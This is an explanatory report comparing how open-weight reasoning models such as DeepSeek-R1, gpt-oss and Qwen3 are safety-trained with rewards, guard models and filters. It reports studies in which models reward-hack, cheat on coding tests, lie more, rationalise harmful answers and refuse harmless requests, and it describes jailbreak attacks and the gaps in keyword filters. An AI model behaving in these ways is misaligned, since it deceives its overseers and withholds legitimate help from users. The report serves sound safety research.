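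DeepSeek-AI used the helpfulness and safety reward models only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the scoring and gets high scores without doing what the developer wanted. In DeepSeek's example, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. This is weaker evidence that longer use of the safety reward model would have led to reward hacking, since the example involves only the helpfulness reward model.

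The model probably trained on few safety questions in those 400 steps. Of DeepSeek-AI's roughly 166,000 reinforcement learning questions, 12,000 were about safety, and each step used 32 questions. If DeepSeek-AI sampled evenly from the full set, the model trained on about 900 safety questions. If the last 400 steps used only general questions, it trained on about 2,000. STAR-1 has 1,000 examples, but DeepSeek-AI's model generated sixteen responses to each question and learned from their scores.

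Even a stage this short can change a model noticeably. During the second reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek-R1's score on AlpacaEval, which tests how well responses match people's preferences, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its mathematics scores rose only slightly. DeepSeek-AI's table of results after each stage includes no safety test, so it doesn't show how much the safety reward increased refusals.

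The timing of the safety reward also helps explain why DeepSeek's distilled models are weak on safety. The roughly 600,000 reasoning examples they learned from came from a checkpoint saved after the first reinforcement learning stage, before DeepSeek-AI had used the safety reward. DeepSeek-AI reused much of the remaining data from DeepSeek-V3. The distilled models therefore could not have learned any behavior that came from the safety reward, although people usually describe them as distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

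### Deliberative alignment in gpt-oss

OpenAI trained gpt-oss with deliberative alignment. As Yamaguchi and colleagues describe it, the model first learns from examples to reason about written safety policies, and a judge model then scores its responses during reinforcement learning.

This gives the model practice in explaining why it should refuse, whereas DeepSeek's safety reward only scores whether a response is safe. The difference is visible in the models' reasoning. When Yamaguchi and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b what equipment a fentanyl laboratory needs and how to buy it without being traced, the model classed the request as disallowed content in its reasoning and cited a policy on "Illicit behavior". When they held the model's reasoning for a prompt fixed, it almost always reached the same outcome, with a standard deviation of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is consistent with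 the reasoning determining whether the model refuses, but a model that refuses most of these requests anyway would also vary little.

DeepSeek and OpenAI also seem to differ on whether to score the reasoning itself. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss as one source for the recommendation not to score it. The concern is that a model penalised for harmful reasoning may learn to hide its intentions. But leaving the reasoning unscored may let harmful instructions appear there, which tests like Huawei's count against a model.

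OpenAI has published much less about its procedure than DeepSeek-AI has. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar et al., 2025) describes the details as undisclosed. OpenAI also appears not to have published gpt-oss's safety examples, or figures for the number of safety prompts, the length of the reinforcement learning, or the weight of the judge's score relative to rewards for correct answers. So we can't tell how much of gpt-oss's high refusal rate comes from the supervised stage and how much from the judge, or whether OpenAI simply did more safety training than DeepSeek-AI.

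### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Kim and colleagues built an open recipe for training a model to reason about safety, called TARS, and compared it with other training methods. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and briefly fine-tuned it on about 3,600 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to harmful prompts. They then used reinforcement learning on 2,000 prompts, some harmful and some harmless, with a different reward for each kind:

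reward for a harmful prompt = format score × safety score

reward for a harmless prompt = format score × helpfulness score

The format score is 1 if the response contains properly marked reasoning and 0 otherwise. The safety score comes from OpenAI's moderation service, a kind of guard model that rates the answer from 0 to 1 on several types of harm, such as violence. If the highest rating is below 0.1, the safety score is 1. Otherwise it is 1 minus that rating, so an answer whose highest rating is 0.7 earns 0.3. As in DeepSeek's recipe, each prompt gets either a safety or a helpfulness score, but here the safety score ignores the reasoning.

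The researchers also trained the same lightly tuned checkpoint by supervised fine-tuning on more DeepSeek-R1 responses, and by a form of DPO. In another comparison, they used the same rewards but left out written reasoning throughout. They gave all these models the same prompts, in five mixtures that were 10% to 90% harmful, and tested them against four attacks.

TARS gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. Reinforcement learning without written reasoning came second, ahead of supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning. Raising the share of harmful prompts made the models trained by reinforcement learning safer but had little effect on the others. In one attack, another model keeps rewording a harmful request until it works. When the models' reasoning was properly formatted, the TARS model resisted this attack 94.45% of the time, and the supervised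 model resisted it 72.97% of the time.

The two models started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same prompts, so the training method very likely caused this gap. But the supervised model was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's responses to harmful prompts, and Kim and colleagues don't mention removing unsafe responses. Supervised training alone on STAR-1, which keeps only responses with top safety scores, made a different 1.5-billion-parameter model much safer. The TARS result may therefore show the advantage of a safety reward over an unreliable teacher more than the advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning. *Beyond SFT* also found an advantage for reinforcement learning, but it was small in most comparisons.

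Kim and colleagues' early experiments also show that a model can exploit a harmlessness reward. When they trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly reached its maximum and the responses became much shorter, because the model could earn the full reward by refusing everything. It began to refuse harmless requests too. This is reward hacking with a safety reward, which DeepSeek's programming example doesn't cover. Adding harmless prompts with their own reward largely solved the problem, and adding harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous reduced unnecessary refusals further. DeepSeek-AI combined safety and helpfulness questions in a similar way, but doesn't specify whether any of the safety questions were harmless ones that sound dangerous.

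The result also depended on the earlier supervised stage. Training longer and at a higher learning rate in that stage made the model's responses less varied. With fewer alternatives to select from, reinforcement learning produced a worse balance between safety and helpfulness.

### How earlier safety training affects later rewards

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) studies this dependence more directly, with a reward that sometimes favours harmful advice. The researchers trained eleven chat models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, to satisfy simulated users, half of whom wanted encouragement to do something harmful. One of these users was an aspiring fashion model who was thinking of taking up smoking to stay thin. A warm but careful response could also earn a high reward. The researchers measured how much more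 each model encouraged harmful behaviour in the users who wanted such encouragement than in the others.

In a setting where the model acted as a life coach, larger models learned less of this behaviour, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harmful encouragement. Size alone does not explain the difference, because two base models with about 7 billion parameters, from the Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 families, did about as badly as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size as the base models showed little or none of it.

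Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the protection to earlier safety training. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model learns only from its own responses. If safety training has made harmful encouragement very rare in those responses, the reward has almost none to reinforce.

The protection was not reliable, however. In the two other settings, general advice and political questions, larger models learned more of the harmful behaviour, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. In the advice setting, the model had to infer from a user's writing style that they wanted approval, and larger models were apparently better at this. When the researchers gave the model a therapist's role, described the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed the clues in the writing style, the pattern was close to that in the life-coach setting.

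The researchers also could not tell in advance which models would resist. In the life-coach setting, the Qwen1.5 chat models with 4 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion parameters all started with no measurable difference in how they treated the two kinds of user. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed that way for the first half of training, then changed sharply and finished worse than the two smaller models. Most standard safety benchmarks did not predict the outcome. Two model families could therefore have similar refusal rates before reinforcement learning and very different ones afterward, even with the same reward.

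### Rewarding misbehaviour directly

Khursheed and colleagues tested how well safety training holds up when later training directly rewards unsafe behaviour. They first trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and being honest. This "character training" combined synthetic documents, supervised examples and reinforcement learning with a judge. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, while penalising it for answering the same kind of request in plain form.

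Without character training, gpt-oss-20b's harmful answers to rewritten requests it had not seen in training rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps, though it still refused almost all plain requests. The models with character training reached 60% after 60 steps and roughly matched gpt-oss-20b after 120. They still reached 65% when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, so a harmlessness reward on some prompts does not cancel out a reward for harm on others. The constitution's rule against harm may not have slowed the change, because a model trained on a constitution without that rule was about as resistant.

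Character training had a clearer effect on the models' reasoning. The character-trained models argued that their rules did not apply in 92% of their harmful answers, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original gpt-oss-20b did so in 34% of its harmful answers after the same harmful training. These excuses resemble those Yong and Bach found in models trained on reasoning data, but here a reward for harmful answers produced them.

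Many developers could reward cheating by accident, though they are unlikely to reward harmful answers on purpose. Khursheed and colleagues also trained the models on coding tasks they could pass by exploiting flaws in the tests. On separate tasks that are impossible to pass honestly, gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and character training did not prevent a rise. The models also took harmful actions slightly more often in an unrelated test of agents. Even training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, which the researchers had not made easy to cheat on, increased lying in one character-trained model.

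These results qualify Cho and colleagues' conclusion. Rewarding a model for passing tests is neutral for safety only if passing requires solving the problem. The harm may also appear as lying or careless actions, which a count of refusals would miss. But Khursheed and colleagues trained one model, and in the refusal experiment the harmful reward was present in half of each batch, so their figures are not estimates of what happens in normal training.

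### Whether the order of stages matters

If each stage can strengthen or weaken what came before, the order of the stages might explain some differences between model families. The clearest experiment on order is in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026). Plaut used DPO to train four chat models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, for safety and for helpfulness in both orders. The models acted as agents on 144 simulated tasks, and separate scores from 0 to 3 measured their safety and helpfulness.

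Plaut measured how much of the first round's effect remained after the second:

safety persistence = (safety then helpfulness − helpfulness only) ÷ (safety only − helpfulness only)

Each term is the safety score of a model trained in that way. A result of 1 means the later helpfulness training preserved all of the safety gain, and 0 means it removed all of it. The average was 0.84, with models ranging from 0.64 to 1.05. When the order was reversed, the models kept almost none of the helpfulness gain, with averages of 0.11 and 0.04 at two training strengths.

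Both orders therefore produced fairly safe models. Safety training in the last round gave nearly the same result as safety training alone, and when it came in the first round, most of its effect remained. In this experiment, the timing of safety training mattered much less than whether a model had it at all.

The result may not carry over to refusals, because most of the tasks were legitimate requests that an agent could carry out carelessly, such as changing a patient's medication without checking the dose. Safe behaviour usually meant gathering information or asking the user, which can be compatible with being helpful. Plaut also acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective, in which case safety would easily survive it. Neither round of training involved reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, the stage most likely to come before or after safety training in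 a reasoning model.

Earlier work is mixed on whether the effects of safety training persist. Khursheed and colleagues cite one study in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under later reinforcement learning for capabilities, and another in which some effects of early alignment training did not last. Cho and colleagues' chat models, which had already had safety training, became at most 4 points more harmful after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but nobody trained the same models in the opposite order.

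Several Chinese developers seem to train for reasoning first. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1 on checkable tasks before using the safety and helpfulness reward models. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe a similar sequence for Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model, with reinforcement learning for reasoning and then for general behaviour. Qwen3-8B is a distilled model, so the order could have affected it only through its teacher.

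Some outside readers have inferred the same order for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, but the evidence is weaker. Moonshot describes a joint stage of reinforcement learning that combines checkable rewards with scores from a model, which doesn't fit a simple sequence. For GLM-4.5, readers inferred the order from the sections of Z.ai's report, which may not match the order of training. "Reasoning first" is only a rough description of any of these recipes, because supervised training usually comes before reinforcement learning and may already include refusals.

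There are plausible arguments for putting preference training either before or after reasoning training. If it comes last, later training on mathematics and code can't weaken its effects. But a model that has already learned to reason at length might respond to pressure on its answers by making its reasoning look harmless. If preference training comes first, the model starts reasoning training with safer habits, which results from Eshuijs and colleagues suggest can be protective, but a long run of rewards for correct answers may then weaken those habits.

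To decide between these arguments, a researcher would have to put one checkpoint through the same reasoning and safety stages in both orders. No published experiment appears to have done this. Checkpoints saved after each stage, such as those available for OLMo 3, show each stage's effect in only one order. In any case, order is a poor explanation for a safety gap between DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Qwen3 model, because both seem to have had their reasoning training first.

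## Guard models and filters outside the weights

Training on safety examples and rewards changes a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets the effects. A developer can also add a separate guard model, which leaves the weights unchanged. A safety gap between two model families may therefore exist only because researchers tested one with its guard on and the other without.

### What a guard model does

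Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen is a typical guard model. It receives instructions, a list of unsafe categories and the conversation (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*). It returns a label (safe, controversial or unsafe) on one line and the type of harm, such as violence or copyright violation, on the next. When it assesses a response, it adds a third line stating whether the response was a refusal.

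These lines take effect only when the software that runs the service reads them and then blocks the request, withdraws the reply or lets it through. Downloaded weights don't include that software. Users can add their own guard, but someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same point about monitoring, classifiers and user bans, which all "require control over access to the model". OpenAI acknowledges in its model card for gpt-oss that other parties will decide for themselves how to keep systems built on the model safe.

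The developer's last chance to affect what users download is therefore before release. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Only improvements to the weights could protect against misuse of downloaded copies. GLM-5.3 refused none of the cyber-security tasks in CyberDualEval, so any such improvements apparently didn't make it refuse that kind of work.

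### DeepSeek's risk control system

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the two-step filter in DeepSeek's own service. After each turn, software compares the user's message with a list of terms common in conversations about safety and ethics. If any match, it sends the message and the response to DeepSeek-V3, the company's non-reasoning chat model, along with eleven written standards. These cover topics including illegal activities, privacy, risky medical and financial advice, and compliance with local laws and policies. DeepSeek-V3 writes an analysis and lists the numbers of any standards the response violates, and the system then decides whether to retract the response.

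The first standard concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Under it, the reviewer must check whether the user has manipulated the model, and must not excuse unsafe content because it comes with a disclaimer. The keyword step saves computation, but it checks only the user's message. A harmful request that avoided every listed term would never reach the reviewer.

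### The same filter on two models

DeepSeek-AI tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 with and without this system on 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, covering 28 risky topics. GPT-4o labelled each response as unsafe, safe or a refusal, and its labels matched human labels on more than 95% of a sample. A second test combined the questions with jailbreak instructions from a collection of 2,232. The gap in the table is the difference between the two unsafe rates, in percentage points.

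| Prompts | System | V3 unsafe | R1 unsafe | Gap | V3 refused | R1 refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Off | 17.6% | 25.2% | 7.6 | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| Plain | On | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.2 | 25.4% | 27.3% |
| Jailbreak | Off | 36.4% | 85.9% | 49.5 | 8.9% | 1.9% |
| Jailbreak | On | 2.3% | 4.3% | 2.0 | 46.5% | 87.3% |

The system shrank the gap between the models by 58% on plain questions and by 96% on jailbreaks. Someone who tried the jailbreaks through DeepSeek's service would conclude that the two models were about equally safe, even though they are almost 50 points apart when run directly from the weights.

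How much the filter helps depends on the model behind it. On jailbreaks it lowered the unsafe rate by 34.1 points for V3 and 81.6 points for R1, because R1 produced far more unsafe responses for it to catch. As a proportion, the effect was nearly the same for both models. The filter removed 94% of V3's unsafe responses to jailbreaks and 95% of R1's, and 70% and 66% of their unsafe responses to plain questions. This suggests a simple rule:

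unsafe rate with filter = unsafe rate without filter × share of unsafe responses the filter misses

If a filter misses the same share of unsafe responses from two models, it shrinks their unsafe rates and the gap between those rates by the same proportion. A filter that misses 5% of unsafe responses reduces a 50-point gap to 2.5 points.

The filter missed about a third of unsafe responses to plain questions but only about a twentieth of unsafe responses to jailbreaks. Jailbreak instructions may be more likely to contain a listed term, and the reviewer has to look for them under the first standard. On plain questions, the filter removed 77% of R1's unsafe responses about illegal activities but only 54% of those involving discrimination, perhaps because prejudiced questions often contain no obvious keyword.

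DeepSeek's filter can only withdraw responses, so refusals rose sharply. R1's refusal rate rose from 5.6% to 27.3% on plain questions and from 1.9% to 87.3% on jailbreaks. Most of the added refusals replaced unsafe responses. On plain questions, R1's refusals rose by 21.7 points while its unsafe responses fell by 16.7, so the other 5 points apparently came from withdrawing safe answers. The same calculation for V3 gives 5 points. Every test question was on a risky topic, so these figures don't measure how often the filter withdraws answers to questions on ordinary topics.

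In this system, DeepSeek-V3 reviewed its own responses. Without review, V3 responded unsafely to more than a third of the jailbreaks, but the review caught nearly all of those responses. A model can evidently recognise unsafe responses that it would itself produce, at least when it has written standards to check against.

### What separates V3 from R1

DeepSeek-AI built V3 and R1 from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the safety gap between them must come from post-training, but the comparison doesn't isolate any one step. V3 had its own supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. R1's supervised data was different, though it reused some of V3's, and R1 had much more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. R1 also had a safety reward late in its training, but without the filter it was still less safe than V3.

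Some of the gap may come from R1's visible reasoning. On HarmBench, where higher scores are safer, V3 scored 67.0 without the filter. R1 scored 35.0 with its reasoning visible and 58.0 with it hidden, so hiding the reasoning closed 23 of the 32 points between the models. A service can hide the reasoning, but anyone who runs the weights can read it. DeepSeek-AI doesn't specify whether the judge in the 1,120-question test saw R1's reasoning, so the effect there could be large or zero.

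The gap between V3 and R1 on plain questions also varies with language. DeepSeek-AI translated its questions into 50 languages and gave full marks for a safe answer, four fifths for a refusal and nothing for an unsafe response. Without the filter, V3 scored 75.3% and R1 74.2%, a gap of about 1 point. Scoring the Chinese and English results the same way gives a gap of about 7 points. The very large gap on jailbreaks is therefore better evidence that R1's post-training left it less safe than V3.

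### Comparing a model with a service

DeepSeek-AI's results for models from other companies include any external safeguards those companies use. R1 ranked last of the six models for safety on plain questions when both DeepSeek models were unfiltered. With DeepSeek's own filtering system on, it ranked second, behind V3 and ahead of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The system also moved R1 from last to second on jailbreaks.

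The filtered ranking is useful to someone choosing between services. The unfiltered ranking compares DeepSeek's weights with products that may have had their own filters. DeepSeek-AI suspects that o1 had a strict filter, because o1 refused 50.4% of plain questions and 79.8% of jailbreaks. If so, these results can't show how much of o1's lead over unfiltered R1 comes from OpenAI's training.

Mixing results measured with and without a filter can also lead to wrong conclusions about a model's strengths. DeepSeek-AI writes that R1 performs exceptionally well on questions about illegal activities. R1's unsafe rate on these questions was 6.6% with the filter, about half that of o1 and Claude, but 28.9% without it, the highest of the six models.

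CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has the same asymmetry. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 and ran them on its own servers. For its safeguard tests, it added no filters to these models or to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, to match how they would run if users hosted them. It tested Anthropic's Claude Opus models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the safeguards the public gets, including any domain-specific classifiers the developer uses.

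CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 clearly malicious cyber-security requests. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI disguised them with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten longer tasks, without openly malicious framing, that involved building working exploits for known flaws in a web browser's code. GLM-5.2 refused none of these. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

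These results are good evidence about the risk of misuse, because someone with bad intentions can run GLM-5.2 without a filter but has to use GPT-5.5 through a service that has one. The results are weaker evidence about training, because a US model's low compliance on biology questions could come from its weights, a classifier or both. For the exploit tasks, CAISI counted how many messages a model completed before it "began blocking or refusing", which combines blocks by a classifier with refusals by the model itself.

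CAISI could probably have separated the models' own refusals from the effects of the external safeguards. It measured capabilities on versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with those safeguards switched off. Running the biology questions on the same versions would have shown how much the models refuse on their own. The comparison among the Chinese models doesn't have this problem, since CAISI ran none of them with a filter. GLM-5.2 was more cautious on biology than the other Chinese models, and this therefore reflects a difference in the weights.

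The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that in a separate evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. According to CAISI, the public configuration of Opus 4.7 includes external safeguards. Unless SaferAI had special access, some of the refusals it counted may have been blocks by a classifier.

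External safeguards can't explain every gap between model families. Huawei's researchers ran all 32 models in their test locally, so gpt-oss's first place must come from its weights and the way the test was scored.

### Two downloadable guards

Alibaba and OpenAI both publish guard models that anyone can download. The main difference is where the guard gets its definition of unsafe content.

Alibaba trained its definition into Qwen3Guard with about 1.19 million labelled requests and responses. The "controversial" label covers content that some services would allow and others would not. To find such content, the Qwen Team trained one stricter and one more permissive classifier by varying the mix of safe and unsafe examples, and applied the label where the two disagreed. The operator chooses strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or loose mode, which treats it as safe.

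The choice between strict and loose mode can matter more than the size of the guard. The Qwen Team measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a guard catches most unsafe content and raises few false alarms. On one set of requests, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. On English responses, the 0.6-billion-parameter version averaged 82.0 and the 8-billion-parameter version 83.9. The best older guard averaged 79.9, but Qwen3Guard's averages use whichever mode did better on each dataset, an advantage the older guards did not have.

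Developers also define unsafe content differently in their policies. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 90.4 in strict mode on the Qwen Team's own set of Chinese responses about politically sensitive topics, while no older guard scored above 46.5. The older guards may have scored lower because they had no rule against such content. A service using Qwen3Guard could therefore look stricter on political questions than one using Meta's Llama Guard, even if both run the same chat model.

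Qwen3Guard-Stream, a second version, checks a response while the chat model is still writing it. Small classifiers added to the final layer of a Qwen3 model label every token, and the guard raises an alarm only after two flagged tokens in a row. It scores about two points lower than the version that checks complete responses. In 86% of tested responses without reasoning, the first flagged token was in the first sentence that people had marked as unsafe. Reasoning was harder to monitor, and the guard caught unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about two thirds of cases.

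OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a reasoning model that takes a written policy and some content, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a decision (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). The policy defines unsafe content and is supplied with each request, so an operator can change the rules by editing it, without retraining the model. OpenAI has also published ready-made policies, such as those in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

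OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the guard had to apply several policies at once and get every label right. The larger guard did so 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b, the model it was trained from. On two public datasets that Alibaba also used, the larger guard had F1 scores of 82.9 and 79.3. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 81.3 and 82.8 in loose mode, so neither guard is clearly better.

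OpenAI also notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about every message takes a lot of computation. Its own services reduce that computation much as DeepSeek's do. Small, fast classifiers first select content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and a larger internal model called Safety Reasoner then reviews it. In some recent launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computation. People who download gpt-oss would have to build and pay for a comparable system themselves.

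### Training a guard's judgments into the weights

A guard can also provide the harmlessness reward during reinforcement learning. The model then learns to produce responses that the guard would accept, and keeps doing so after the guard is removed. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-4B this way and, in a separate experiment, left the weights unchanged and applied the streaming guard from outside, so the two approaches can be roughly compared on the same model.

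The team tried two rewards. The first gave 1 if Qwen3Guard judged both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The second started from a helpfulness score produced by another model, then applied two caps:

- If the reasoning or answer was unsafe, the reward could be no higher than −10.
- If the answer was a refusal, the reward could be no higher than −5.

A refusal was therefore usually better than an unsafe answer, and a safe, helpful answer was usually better than either. The training prompts came from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests, many of them disguised. The team sampled eight responses to each prompt and dropped prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe, since these would have given the model little to learn from.

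In the external experiment, when the streaming guard detected unsafe text, software deleted the recent part of the response and prompted the model to continue more safely, up to five times. The table shows results on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless WildJailbreak prompts set aside for testing. WildGuard, an older guard model, labelled the responses so that Qwen3Guard did not evaluate responses it had influenced.

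| Version of Qwen3-4B | Safe, thinking off | Safe, thinking on | Refused, thinking off | Refused, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.7% | 59.0% | 12.9% | 6.5% |
| Trained on safety reward only | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 95.2% |
| Trained on safety and helpfulness | 98.1% | 97.4% | 5.3% | 6.2% |
| Original with external guard | 95.7% | 88.9% | not reported | not reported |

With the safety reward alone, the model became safe by refusing almost everything. If the refusal rates cover all 2,210 prompts, it must have refused more than 130 of the 210 harmless prompts with thinking off. With the combined reward, it was almost as safe and refused very little. In one example, a user asked how a character in a thriller might make a grandmother's fall down the stairs look accidental. The original model described a method, while the retrained one gave advice about motive, suspense and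 consequences. Counting only refusals would miss most of this improvement.

When a large Qwen model served as a stricter judge, the combined reward and the external guard scored almost the same with thinking off, at 86.5% and 85.7%. With thinking on, the combined reward scored 83.4% and the guard 72.0%. This comparison somewhat favours training, because the training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts. Training with the combined reward also lowered the model's score on GPQA, a test of advanced science, from 55.9% to 51.2% with thinking on. The external guard did not change the weights, but it made users wait for an average of 70 extra tokens with thinking off and 101 with thinking on.

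Someone who downloads the original Qwen3-4B weights does not get the guard's protection, whereas the retrained version, a separate download called Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, keeps its improvement. In *Improve model card*, nielsr proposed that the retrained model's page on the hosting site Hugging Face link to the guard's report.

Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard from finished Qwen3 chat models, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard from finished gpt-oss models, so neither guard can explain how safe the original models are. Alibaba could have used Qwen3Guard as a reward for later Qwen models, but the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes only the experiment on Qwen3-4B. If Alibaba did, those later models would have an unfair advantage in any test that uses Qwen3Guard as the judge.

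Safety Reasoner is a more plausible source of rewards for gpt-oss, because OpenAI developed it before releasing gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI trained it by rewarding decisions that matched those of human experts, so it could in principle have scored another model's responses. But OpenAI describes it as a tool for deployed services, discusses deliberative alignment separately, and does not indicate that Safety Reasoner was the judge in gpt-oss's training.

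Teaching a model to classify harmful content doesn't necessarily make its own answers safer. OpenAI tested its guards as ordinary chat models, a use it advises against. On difficult conversations about non-violent crime, gpt-oss-20b avoided unsafe output 65.6% of the time, and the guard trained from it did so 58.5% of the time. The guard's rate was 8.7 points lower than the original model's on violent crime and 10.1 points higher on sexual content involving minors. A guard's judgments affect how a chat model answers only if the developer uses them to train that model, as the Qwen Team did with Qwen3-4B.

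## What developers disclose about their safety training

The Qwen Team has disclosed how it used a guard model to reward Qwen3-4B for safe answers, but its account doesn't cover Alibaba's larger or later models. Such omissions are common, and they make it harder for outsiders to explain why a company's models are more or less safe than others.

Developers publish three kinds of information about safety. Test results show how the finished model behaves. Method descriptions list what went into the training, such as refusal examples or a harmlessness reward, and sometimes give the amounts. A few developers also publish the training data and the checkpoints saved between stages.

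Test results alone can't show why models differ in safety. If one model refuses 90% of harmful requests and another refuses 60%, the scores don't explain the gap. Developers' descriptions of their training methods can suggest possible causes. For example, OpenAI's account of deliberative alignment makes it reasonable to suspect that this training is why gpt-oss refuses so often. But nobody outside OpenAI can test that by training gpt-oss without deliberative alignment.

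Anyone with the checkpoints from before and after a training stage can measure the effect of the whole stage. To isolate the effect of one ingredient, researchers have to repeat the stage with only that ingredient changed, which requires the starting checkpoint, the data and the training settings. Yong and Bach could retrain s1.1-7B with 50 added safety examples because its 1,000 reasoning examples were public and its starting checkpoint was a Qwen model that anyone can download. They could not have done the same with DeepSeek's distilled models, because DeepSeek hasn't published the 800,000 examples it used.

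### What ten developers' reports contain

The table covers ten model families from 2025, the generation that many published safety comparisons tested. Five come from Chinese developers. The other five are gpt-oss, OLMo 3 from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, and Magistral, the first reasoning models from the French company Mistral. The entries are based on each family's main technical report or model card, plus separate documents on guard models for Qwen3 and gpt-oss. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 describes a chat model that the company later developed into a reasoning model.

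"Amounts" means the developer gives figures, and "general" means it mentions the ingredient without figures. The first column lists the starting checkpoint if the developer names it.

| Model | Starting checkpoint | Safety data in SFT | Harmlessness reward | Guard model or filter | Safety results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Own base model | Not stated | Amounts | General | Amounts |
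| Qwen3 | Own base models | Not stated | Amounts, for one version of Qwen3-4B | Amounts | Amounts, for Qwen3-4B |
| Kimi K2 | Own base model | Not stated | General | Not stated | Amounts |
| GLM-4.5 | Own base model | Not stated | General | Not stated | Amounts |
| MiniMax-M1 | Own base model | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| gpt-oss | General | General | General | General | Amounts |
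| OLMo 3 | Own base models | Amounts, with data | Not stated | Not stated | Amounts |
| Llama-Nemotron | Meta's Llama chat models | Amounts, with data | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4, a chat model | General | Not stated | Not stated | Amounts |
| Magistral | Mistral's own chat models | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Developers are most open about the starting checkpoint. Nine of the ten name it, which is enough to tell whether the model already refused harmful requests before its reasoning training. When the checkpoint is public, researchers can also make a rough comparison of the model before and after that training. For instance, Mistral trained the smaller Magistral model from a chat model that anyone can download. Mistral's report has no safety results, but researchers could measure how refusals differ between the two models. They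 could not tell which part of the training caused the difference.

The Western developers disclose more about their supervised safety data. NVIDIA's public dataset has roughly 33 million examples, of which about 31,000 (0.1%) are safety examples. Ai2 has also released its safety examples, while OpenAI and Microsoft mention safety data without giving amounts. Mistral and the five Chinese developers do not state how many safety examples they used at this stage.

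The pattern reverses for harmlessness rewards, which more Chinese than Western developers describe. DeepSeek gives the size of the dataset behind its safety reward model. Moonshot describes a procedure in which one model writes disguised harmful requests, Kimi responds, and a third model marks each response as a pass or a fail. Z.ai trained a reward model on comparisons by human annotators, who considered safety, accuracy, and how well a response followed instructions. Among the Western developers, only OpenAI describes rewarding safe responses.

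Some of these omissions probably reflect real differences in training. Mistral lists the components of Magistral's reward, which cover format, correctness, length and language. Microsoft used reinforcement learning for only one version of Phi-4-reasoning, on about 6,000 mathematics problems. When a developer describes a reward this fully without mentioning safety, the reward most likely had no safety component. The omission is much weaker evidence when a report only sketches the training. DeepSeek's breakdown of its supervised data falls between these two cases because it gives exact counts but includes a broad general category.

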